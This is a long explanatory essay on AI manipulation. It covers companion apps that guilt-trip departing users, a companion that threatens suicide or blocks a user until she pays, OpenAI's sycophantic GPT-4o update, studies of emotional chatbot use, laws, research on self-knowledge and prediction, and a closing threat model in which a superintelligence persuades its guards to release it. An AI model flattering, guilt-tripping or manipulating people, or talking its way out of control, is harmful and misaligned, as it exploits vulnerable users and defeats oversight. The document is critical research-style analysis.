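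The frequency of each tactic is some evidence that the apps had not learned a strategy for keeping people talking. If they had optimised their farewells for this, the curiosity hook would probably have been the most common tactic, since it was the most effective and had few drawbacks. It made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies. The most common tactic, telling users that they were leaving too soon, was one of the least effective. However, regular users may react differently from other people, so the apps could still have learned what works on their own customers.

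The behaviour may also come from fiction. Other users often create the characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A language model playing a possessive vampire will probably object when someone leaves, because possessive vampires do so in stories. The company benefits from the longer conversation and could prevent these objections, but may never have asked for them.

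The audit also provides no evidence that the apps tailored their replies to users' emotions. Each conversation used a new account or a fresh chat, and the simulated users were not meant to be in any particular mood. Researchers could check for tailoring without access to the models by running the paired conversations proposed earlier, one with a lonely user and one with a user who is not lonely, on the apps.

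### What users of companion apps report

Longer relationships are harder to study. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, as young adults, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion for between one month and two years. The participants had used companion apps and general assistants such as ChatGPT, and 13 of them shared excerpts from their chats.

Several users described companions that seemed to need them. When one man wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. A woman said that her companion questioned her love every morning and would not accept her reassurance. Another woman received notifications while visiting her human boyfriend, including one asking why she was with "a person and not me".

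In the most extreme case, a woman tried to leave a companion on Character.AI after it became controlling, and it threatened to kill itself. The company's model produced the threat, but another user had created the companion and based it on a mentally ill character from a novel, so it would be hard to attribute the threat to anybody's plan for keeping customers.

The link to revenue was clearest for a woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments. Winning him back took so many messages that she used up her free allowance and had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep users, and they propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interfaces that exploit the impulse to build and look after relationships. Their evidence shows that the company could profit from the arguments, but not that anyone designed them for this purpose,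 because the researchers heard from users, not developers.

Some of these replies do respond to the user's emotions. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, and it encouraged him to say more, which made him feel better. It then asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief" and offered to keep talking. The same attention to his feelings comforted him and prolonged the conversation. The study had 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, so it can't show how common this is.

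*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because it went with less human contact. The researchers adjusted for the nearly two thirds of participants who dropped out, but they did not randomly assign people to use a companion. Some people may have turned to the app because their friendships were already fading.

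Some users care about their AI companions. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) mentions an earlier De Freitas finding that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The review concludes that the 12 studies it covers do not establish either attachment or addiction to AI companions and social robots. In attachment theory, people want to stay near an attachment figure, turn to it when distressed, use it as a base from which to explore, and suffer when separated from it. Addiction requires something like loss of control, or continued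 use despite real harm.

This criticism concerns the evidence, and later studies with better measures might still find attachment or addiction. The paper also describes its selection of studies as incomplete. But manipulation doesn't require attachment or addiction. The participants who stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" had known the chatbot for as little as five minutes.

### The GPT-4o update

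The clearest public case of a side effect where the company has explained its training involves a general assistant, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

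During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, for things like accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse, though the company had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

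Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. User approval had therefore been both a reward in training and a reason to release this version.

The episode resembles what researchers saw earlier when they trained chatbots on simulated users' approval. It is weaker evidence of a learned strategy aimed at individuals, because OpenAI did not say in its account whether some kinds of user received more flattery than others. OpenAI's explanation is also an early assessment, and the company did not publish a comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs signal, which would show how much difference the signal made.

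OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay them. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the company never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The objection is reasonable, because tests can catch only the forms of manipulation that testers have thought to look for. Standard tests also missed the harmful advice in the experiments on simulated users.

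### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have also studied how people use ChatGPT emotionally. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used a language model to check more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence on the chatbot. No human read the conversations. The analysis concentrated on voice conversations and heavy users of voice.

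Most people showed these signs rarely or never. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most of the emotional conversations came from the top tenth, and a few people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations. Averages over all users would hide this group, so a company that wanted to know whether its product was harming people would have to look for it specifically.

The method also bears on whether companies can detect emotions. In this study, a company automatically sorted millions of private conversations by signs of loneliness, and the results agreed to some extent with a survey of the users. For instance, people who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional signs. Phang and colleagues used the classifications for research, but a less scrupulous company could use the same technique to find vulnerable customers, without the watches and sensors that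 earlier studies relied on. It is less clear whether the technique could find the right moment to influence them, because the researchers checked it against people's general views of ChatGPT and not against their mood at the time.

The two organisations ran a four-week experiment to learn how chatbot use affects people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in full. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the study. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

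The expressive voice is a rare example of designers changing a deployed assistant's emotional manner in an experiment. People talked to it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Some of the gap between voice and text may exist because speaking takes longer. The fairer comparison is between the two voices, and people used the expressive one about 11% more. Phang and colleagues found more signs of emotion in the expressive voice's speech than in the neutral voice's, but no clear increase in users' replies.

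People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally by the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. Since people chose how much to use it, these links may run in either direction. Someone who had a lonely month might well have talked to ChatGPT more.

Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with the expressive voice were less dependent on it than those with text, by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If an expressive voice gets people to talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them dependent, comparing people with equal use would hide that effect. The advantage of the voices also faded among heavier users.

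Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They had no group without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been. Most participants also stopped soon after their required five minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the heavy users who matter most.

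### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when a technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers systems that distort people's decisions as an objective or only as an effect, so a company cannot avoid it by showing that nobody intended the manipulation.

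De Freitas and colleagues think the farewell tactics fit the Act's idea of manipulation. This is doubtful in ordinary cases because the Act requires significant harm, and 82 extra seconds of conversation would hardly qualify. The case is much stronger for a companion that threatens suicide when a vulnerable person tries to leave. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it does not mention loneliness. It also applies only where significant harm is likely.

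The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use cameras to check whether staff look cheerful, but could use a system that detects fatigue in pilots, because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. A system that infers sadness from the words of a message falls outside the ban, and so does a companion app that someone uses at home. The ban therefore doesn't cover the setting where current language models have the most information about people's feelings.

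Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The provisions on fines took effect in August 2025, and regulators had announced no fines under the bans by the end of that year.

China's approach is more direct. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft forbids emotional manipulation and bars providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Providers would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and make sure companions let users leave when they ask. The rule on leaving would apply to many of the replies in the farewell audit, whether or not they harmed anyone.

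The same draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to step in when they detect extreme distress or addiction. To comply, a provider would have to build the kind of emotional model that a manipulator needs. The rule treats the use of the model as the danger, whereas the European ban on emotion recognition forbids the inference itself in the settings it covers.

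American states have concentrated on disclosure and suicide prevention. Neither New York's nor California's law on AI companions forbids a companion from making an adult feel guilty about leaving. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties. It also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break for users the operator knows to be minors, and it lets people who have suffered an injury sue.

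Courts have not resolved the question either. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her son's suicide. A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial on whether the chatbot had manipulated him. When regulators have punished a companion company, they have relied on other laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages.

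## Whether a machine could know people better than they know themselves

In *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, Harari (2020) gives an equation in which the power to "hack" people equals biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data. He argued that whoever has enough of all three "can understand me better than I understand myself", and can then predict people's feelings and decisions, manipulate them, and eventually make their decisions for them. He expected that some companies and governments would soon be able to do this to everyone.

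Harari realised he was gay only at 21, and thinks an AI system could have detected this sooner and revealed it to advertisers or an authoritarian government (Fortune, 2019). The Facebook Likes study described earlier makes this sound plausible, since its model distinguished a gay man from a straight man 88% of the time. But if 5% of men are gay and the model flags the 5% with the highest scores, only about 42% of the flagged men will be gay, assuming the scores follow bell curves. The men in the study had also stated their orientation on their profiles. A teenager who hasn't yet realised he is gay may Like different things, and the study didn't test anyone in that position.

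"Knowing someone better" can mean several things. Suppose a user says goodbye to a companion app and then stays for another half hour. The app might have predicted this better than the user could. It might also have been better at identifying what the user was feeling, why they stayed, or whether they would, on reflection, approve of having stayed.

Each kind of knowledge about a person needs its own test. Researchers can compare predictions of behaviour by recording the machine's forecast and the person's own, then seeing what the person does. They can test knowledge of causes by changing a supposed cause at random and comparing its real effect with what people say about it. Present feelings are harder to test because the best record of a feeling is usually the person's own report, so the test would treat the person as correct from the start. What a person would conclude on reflection is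 harder still to test, because a system that supplies things to reflect on can change the conclusion.

In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari argues that for people to hand decisions to algorithms, the algorithms' recommendations only have to be better on average than people's own choices, which are often terrible. By that standard, the claim that a machine could know people better than they know themselves depends as much on people's poor self-knowledge as on the machine's ability.

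### How well people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case against self-knowledge. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

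People can also be wrong about what affects their feelings. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions largely as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause them.

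They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general. They admit that their own predictions were no better than the participants'. Even in this famous attack on self-knowledge, they accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans, though not about why they feel what they feel.

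Philosophers have questioned what the stocking experiment shows. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that position may have made the last pair look brighter to some people. Someone who then said "I chose the brightest" would be giving their real reason, even though the pair was no brighter than the others. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that psychologists confuse a decision process with its causes. Introspection might reveal the process accurately without revealing what triggered it.

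Both replies may defend introspection, but they don't help the shopper much. A shop that puts its most profitable stockings on the right can exploit the effect of position whether that effect works through brightness or through habit. Self-knowledge protects people from manipulation only if it includes knowledge of outside causes, and the original results still suggest that people are bad at recognising those causes.

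People report what drove their choices much more accurately when they consciously weigh the options. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size and traffic noise for homes. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

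Other people then saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly. Their guesses correlated with the estimates at about 0.63 on average for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own correlations. So the participants probably had some private access to how they were choosing. They were less accurate in describing their method, such as whether they ignored all but the most important feature. Between 35% and 47% described it entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

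These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. People can know how much they cared about the kitchen and still not notice that the order of the photographs affected them. The participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, which shoppers rarely do.

The study's standard of truth was an algorithm's estimate from 100 choices, so people could at best match the algorithm. Most studies of personality and mood instead treat people's own answers as the truth. Neither design can show whether the person or the algorithm is more accurate. That would require an independent outcome, such as a later choice that both predict.

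### How well people predict their own feelings

*Do We Know What We Enjoy?* summarises Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert's main findings on affective forecasting, which means predicting how one will feel. People are usually right about whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they overestimate how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last, an error Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias. For example, someone may expect a break-up to ruin the year but feel better by spring.

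Researchers dispute the size of the bias. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes an objection by Linda Levine and colleagues, who attribute much of it to how researchers word their questions. For example, when people predict how they will feel if their candidate loses, they may be thinking of their feelings about the election. If researchers later ask how they feel in general, their answers will also reflect unrelated things such as lunch and the weather. The two answers would differ even if the prediction about the election was accurate. Wilson and Gilbert have defended their findings.

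*Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* points out that in some studies people underestimate their future feelings or predict them accurately. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people predict the intensity of their emotions more accurately than their frequency or duration. Medical students who were better at predicting intensity were more satisfied with their training programmes several months later. People's forecasts of their feelings are therefore useful but flawed, and a machine may be able to improve on them somewhat.

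Gilbert and colleagues showed in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009) that predicting how someone will feel can take very little information. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to *Time*, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile, while others saw only how another woman had rated a date with him. The women who saw only the rating made more accurate predictions. The same happened when students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers. In both cases, people wrongly believed that information about the event itself would be more useful.

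The experiments were small, with 25 people in one and 88 in the other, and the dates lasted only five minutes. But a recommender has an enormous amount of data on other people's reactions. It can predict how much someone will enjoy a film from the reactions of people with similar tastes, without any deep insight into the person. It may seem to know people better than they know themselves partly because it has this data, which they could also use if someone told them how others felt.

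A fair test of mood prediction would ask people each morning how they expect to feel at several times that day, give a model their earlier ratings and sensor data, and compare both forecasts with what they later report. The phone and watch studies described earlier compared models with each person's average mood but not with the person's own forecasts. Most people presumably know roughly what their average mood is, and they also know about events that could change it, such as a funeral that afternoon. Since the models using sensor data improved only slightly on the average, they would probably be less accurate than people's own forecasts, though a model that also had access to people's calendars might be more accurate.

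### What friends and Facebook Likes reveal

Other people can judge some characteristics better than the person concerned. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by friends and strangers, using behaviour and test results as the standard. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were better at judging intellect, perhaps because self-esteem biases people's opinions of their own intelligence. Friends and strangers judged extraversion, which is easy to see, about as well as the people themselves did.

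*Self-Knowledge*, a review of the research, gives two possible reasons for gaps like these. People may push unwelcome knowledge out of mind, or they may have no conscious access to the mental process involved. A machine does not need to protect the user's self-esteem, so it could do well where vanity or fear misleads people. It would have less of an advantage with anxiety and other inner states that have few outward signs.

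*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) led to many headlines about machines knowing people better than their families do. Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question personality questionnaire. Friends and relatives described many of the volunteers on a ten-question version. The computer's predictions from Facebook Likes correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for descriptions by Facebook friends. If the scores follow bell curves, the computer could tell whether someone was above or below average on a trait about 69% of the time, and a friend could about 66% of the time.

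According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the researchers also calculated that the computer needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, so the computer would usually beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

The comparison favoured the computer in some ways. Its model was trained on thousands of completed questionnaires solely to predict the scores, whereas a friend had no training and answered only ten questions, which give a less precise measure than a hundred. A friend might do much better at predicting how the volunteer would react to a particular insult or a death in the family.

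The study scored the computer against the volunteers' own answers, so its main result can't show that the computer knew them better than they knew themselves. If a man who bullies his colleagues rates himself as kind, a model that detects the bullying and rates him as unkind would be marked wrong, because a perfect score requires matching his own rating.

Youyou and colleagues also compared how well the computer's personality scores and people's self-ratings predicted things such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's scores predicted some of these better. This test is closer to what Harari has in mind, because it doesn't use the personality questionnaire as the standard. But people's ratings of their own personality are only a small part of what they know about themselves. Someone who takes drugs, for example, generally knows it without having to infer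 it from their personality.

### Simulating a thousand people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used much richer information. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, beginning with their life stories. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would. They then compared its answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' lives and opinions.

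People don't always give the same answers twice. The participants repeated the survey two weeks later and matched 81.25% of their earlier answers, while the model matched 68.85%. To allow for people's inconsistency, the researchers divided one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matched ÷ share the person repeated = 68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85

The model matched only 69% of the answers, though news reports often described it as an AI copy that is "85% accurate". Random guessing would have matched 27%, and a model given only people's age, gender, race and politics did far better than guessing. A later version of the study used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and tried giving the model other answers from the participants' surveys as well.

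| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's original answers | Divided by the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A model could score 1 and still know less about a person than the person does. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time, perhaps through carelessness. If asked twice, they will give the same answer both times 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A model that always predicts their usual answer will be right 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10. It would appear to know them better than they know themselves, although they could easily have said what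 their usual answer was. Retaking a survey measures consistency, and nobody asked the participants to predict their own answers.

The model also depended on what people had disclosed. Park and colleagues estimate that participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four more in ten. For instance, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Such inferences make skilful use of what people know about themselves but do not exceed it.

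The simulations did worst at predicting how participants would act. In five games with real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, participants' choices on the two occasions differed by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's predictions from the interviews were off by 0.28, the same as predicting the average choice for everyone. Adding the survey answers didn't help. The simulations' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money, whatever the person had said about themselves. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without revealing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake.

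*Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the study the strongest evidence so far that a model can match a particular person, but adds that the study covers a narrow part of what matching a person would involve. It didn't test whether a simulation could fool anyone in conversation, let alone someone close to the person, or whether it could keep matching the person as they changed.

In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a large language model they had trained on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. This is strong evidence that one system can learn regularities across many kinds of decision. But the decisions came from laboratory tasks with a few options, such as choosing between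 gambles, and the researchers did not ask the participants to forecast their own choices.

Studies of "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people from detailed surveys, have had weaker results. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between a twin's answers and its human's. Detailed personal data helped show how people differed from one another but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.

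This conflicts with the interview study less than it seems to. If 90% of people agree with a statement, a model that answers "agree" for everyone is 90% accurate without any information about individuals. That accuracy would not raise its correlation score, which measures how well a model tells people apart. The twins were also tested on a wider range of new tasks.

Park and colleagues tested for the same weakness by comparing each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. When the model was given only demographic facts, its answers matched the generic simulation's 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time. When it was given the interview and survey answers, its answers matched the generic simulation's 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. So with enough information the model captures something individual, at least about attitudes.

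### What greater intelligence would add

Whether a superintelligence would do much better depends on what the data contains. Suppose a woman rings her mother on 70% of Sundays, and nothing in the data distinguishes those Sundays from the others. The best prediction is that she will ring every Sunday, which is right 70% of the time. A more intelligent predictor can't improve on this with the same data.

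More data can raise the limit. Suppose her watch shows whether she slept well. After a good night, which is half the time, she rings on 95% of Sundays, and after a bad night on 45%. A predictor can now say that she will ring after a good night and won't after a bad one, and will be right (95% + 55%) ÷ 2 = 75% of the time. In general, for each pattern d in the data, the best predictor picks the most likely action a:

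highest possible accuracy = Σ_d P(d) × the largest P(a | d)

In Harari's equation, doubling the computing power doubles the ability to hack people. In this example, more computing power helps only until the predictor has found every useful pattern. A more intelligent predictor may notice, for instance, that she rings less after watching certain programmes. But nobody can prove that no patterns remain. When today's models stop improving, the data may contain no more useful information, or the models may not be clever enough to find it.

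The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known attempt to find a limit on how well people's lives can be predicted. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that 160 research teams had tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from each child's birth to age nine. The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that an expert had picked.

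Many teams using different methods reached roughly the same accuracy, which suggests that the data was the main constraint. But a few thousand families is a small sample for finding complicated patterns in 13,000 variables, and the methods are now several years old. The outcomes also depended on events that no childhood survey could record, such as an employer going bankrupt. When a system predicts whether someone will click within the next minute, there is much less time for unexpected events to change the outcome.

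In the first version of the interview study, simulations using GPT-4o matched 68.85% of people's answers. In the second, Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, matched 69.4% with the same interviews. Adding survey answers raised accuracy by 3.4 points. The versions didn't score exactly the same questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that on this task the newer model was limited more by information than by intelligence. More of the same kind of information may not help much either, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview.

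A superintelligence, though, could gather new data instead of relying on a fixed set. It could ask someone the most informative question, or notice that they always avoid one subject and return to it a week later. It could also run experiments, which give even present systems an advantage over introspection in finding the causes of behaviour. A shopping site can randomise the order of its products and measure how much position matters, whereas a shopper chooses once and then invents a reason. With enough visits, the site could even estimate the effect for one regular customer.

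Machines can also record people's past opinions more reliably than people remember them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students changed their opinions after writing essays against their own views. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students reported their new opinions as their old ones. A system that had stored their original answers could detect the change they had missed. This may weaken the argument that users will resist a feed when their opinions drift, because they may not remember what they used to think.

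People can know what they have decided to do before their behaviour shows it. A woman who rings her mother every Sunday may decide on Saturday not to, and no record of her past behaviour would reveal this. A machine could ask her, but its forecast would then depend on her self-knowledge and honesty.

### When people hear the prediction

A prediction can change what it predicts. Someone who hears that they will order the pizza may order the salad to prove the prediction wrong. If they always do the opposite of what they hear predicted, no definite prediction that reaches them can be right, however intelligent the forecaster.

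This doesn't make all public forecasts impossible. Imagine that an app tells its users what share of them will stay after saying goodbye, and that they resent being predictable, so that

share who stay = 0.9 − 0.6 × the announced share

If the app announces that 90% will stay, only 36% do, and if it announces 30%, 72% stay. If it announces 56.25%, exactly that share stays, so the forecast is correct. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast of an election is possible as long as voters' reactions change smoothly with the published figure. Finding that forecast requires knowing how people will react to it, which may be harder than making the original prediction.

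The limit applies only to forecasts that people hear about. It doesn't affect a company that keeps its prediction secret and uses it to time a message, so it doesn't protect the people who most need protection. Publishing the prediction would give users a chance to defy it.

A system can also influence people by telling them what they feel, even when it is wrong. In a 1967 experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to a fake heartbeat that they believed was their own. It sped up before electric shocks but not when a snake appeared. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds weren't their heartbeat. But when asked, they didn't report being any less afraid.

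Psychologists are now cautious about small experiments from that period. Still, the result points to a risk that depends little on accurate knowledge. If people come to believe that a watch or a chatbot knows their feelings better than they do, a false reading could change what they do. Barrett holds that categorising a state as fear helps to make it fear. If she is right, a label presented with confidence might even change the feeling itself.

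### Who has the last word

Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the special weight that people's statements about their own minds normally carry. If someone says they have a headache, others usually accept it without asking for evidence. This authority isn't absolute, since a man who shouts that he isn't angry may be wrong and may later admit it.

A machine could in principle correct people in such cases. Suppose it classifies a user as angry, the user denies being angry, and most users in this position later say that they were. If this happened many times, it would be some evidence that the machine recognises anger better than people do at the time. But researchers would have to hide the machine's output until people had given their later judgement, because otherwise people might simply adopt it. Even then, the evidence for the machine's accuracy would come from what people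 eventually said about themselves. If its output contradicted what everyone said both at the time and afterwards, there would be little reason to think it was right about what they felt.

Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people don't normally find out what they intend by examining evidence about themselves. A patient deciding whether to have an operation thinks about the pain, the risks and the likely benefit. If an algorithm gives a 95% chance that she will agree, she still has to make up her mind, because the prediction gives her no reason for or against the operation.

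The argument is right about what deciding involves, but it doesn't show that people are good at predicting their own behaviour. Someone can sincerely decide to stop using an app at ten o'clock and still be using it at midnight, as the app predicted. The app may then predict the user's behaviour better than the user does, but the decision to stop still belongs to the user. The accuracy of the prediction doesn't excuse designing the app to defeat that decision.

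Another view is that really understanding emotions requires having them. In a 1982 thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something when she first sees red. In the same way, a machine might know every regularity of grief without knowing what grief is like. If so, it would in one sense know less about a mourner than any other mourner does.

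That would matter to someone looking for companionship, but it offers little protection against manipulation. The speed-dating experiment suggests that imagining a situation isn't always the best way to predict one's reaction to it, since a single rating from a stranger was more useful than a photograph and an attempt to imagine the date. A system meant to keep a mourner's attention for another hour has to predict what will hold it, and it may learn to do this without any understanding of what the mourner is going through.

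The most dangerous version of Harari's claim concerns what people would want on reflection. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned about rulers who claim to know what their subjects "really" want. Such rulers can ignore what people say and coerce them in the name of their true selves, while denying that this is coercion. Berlin accepted that it can sometimes be right to force people to do something for their own good, for example to protect their health, but he objected to pretending that they had therefore chosen it.

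A machine that accurately predicted people's considered wishes would make the pretence more convincing. One safeguard would be to let people hear the prediction, question the reasons for it and reject it. But the research on changing preferences described earlier shows that even their agreement would mean little if the system had spent months shaping what they wanted. A company that cites two hours of nightly use as proof that its users really want to stay has much weaker evidence than such a prediction, because it has only measured what they did.

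## Expert judgement on superhuman manipulation

No superintelligence exists, so nobody can test whether one would manipulate people better than any human could. Experts have to reason from weaker systems, and they disagree about how far those findings extend. Some think a superintelligence could talk people into almost anything, while others think people are hard to persuade when something important is at stake, however clever the speaker.

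### The catastrophic argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help a machine gain control. A machine with this ability could recruit human supporters, persuade the people guarding it to let it out, or persuade governments to adopt a policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, and manipulation is one of several means they describe. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has often warned about manipulation in particular. Put together, their arguments rest on five premises:

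1. A superintelligent system has goals that people would oppose.
2. To reach them, it needs people to act or to refrain from acting.
3. It models people well enough to find what moves them.
4. It can try many approaches on many people.
5. People's defences do not keep up.

If all five are true, the system can get people to help it, or to stand aside, when they would refuse if they understood what it was doing.

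Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise about goals by arguing that engineers cannot choose what a model they train ends up pursuing. The chatbots that learned to encourage drug use because it won approval are a small example of training producing behaviour nobody had asked for. But researchers had picked those chatbots' objective, and no experiment on a small model can establish what a superintelligence would pursue. Even if the premise about goals is false, the other premises matter because a government or a criminal could give an obedient system a goal that the people it targets would oppose.

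Present evidence also can't show how much a superintelligence would need people. Hinton has pointed out that someone who can manipulate people can get them to invade a building in Washington without going there. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Truth Terminal, an AI-run account on the social network X, which received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. This example supports their wider worry more than the argument about manipulation. If people will openly give a machine money, it can hire help, and a system that can hire people or break into computers has less need to manipulate anyone.

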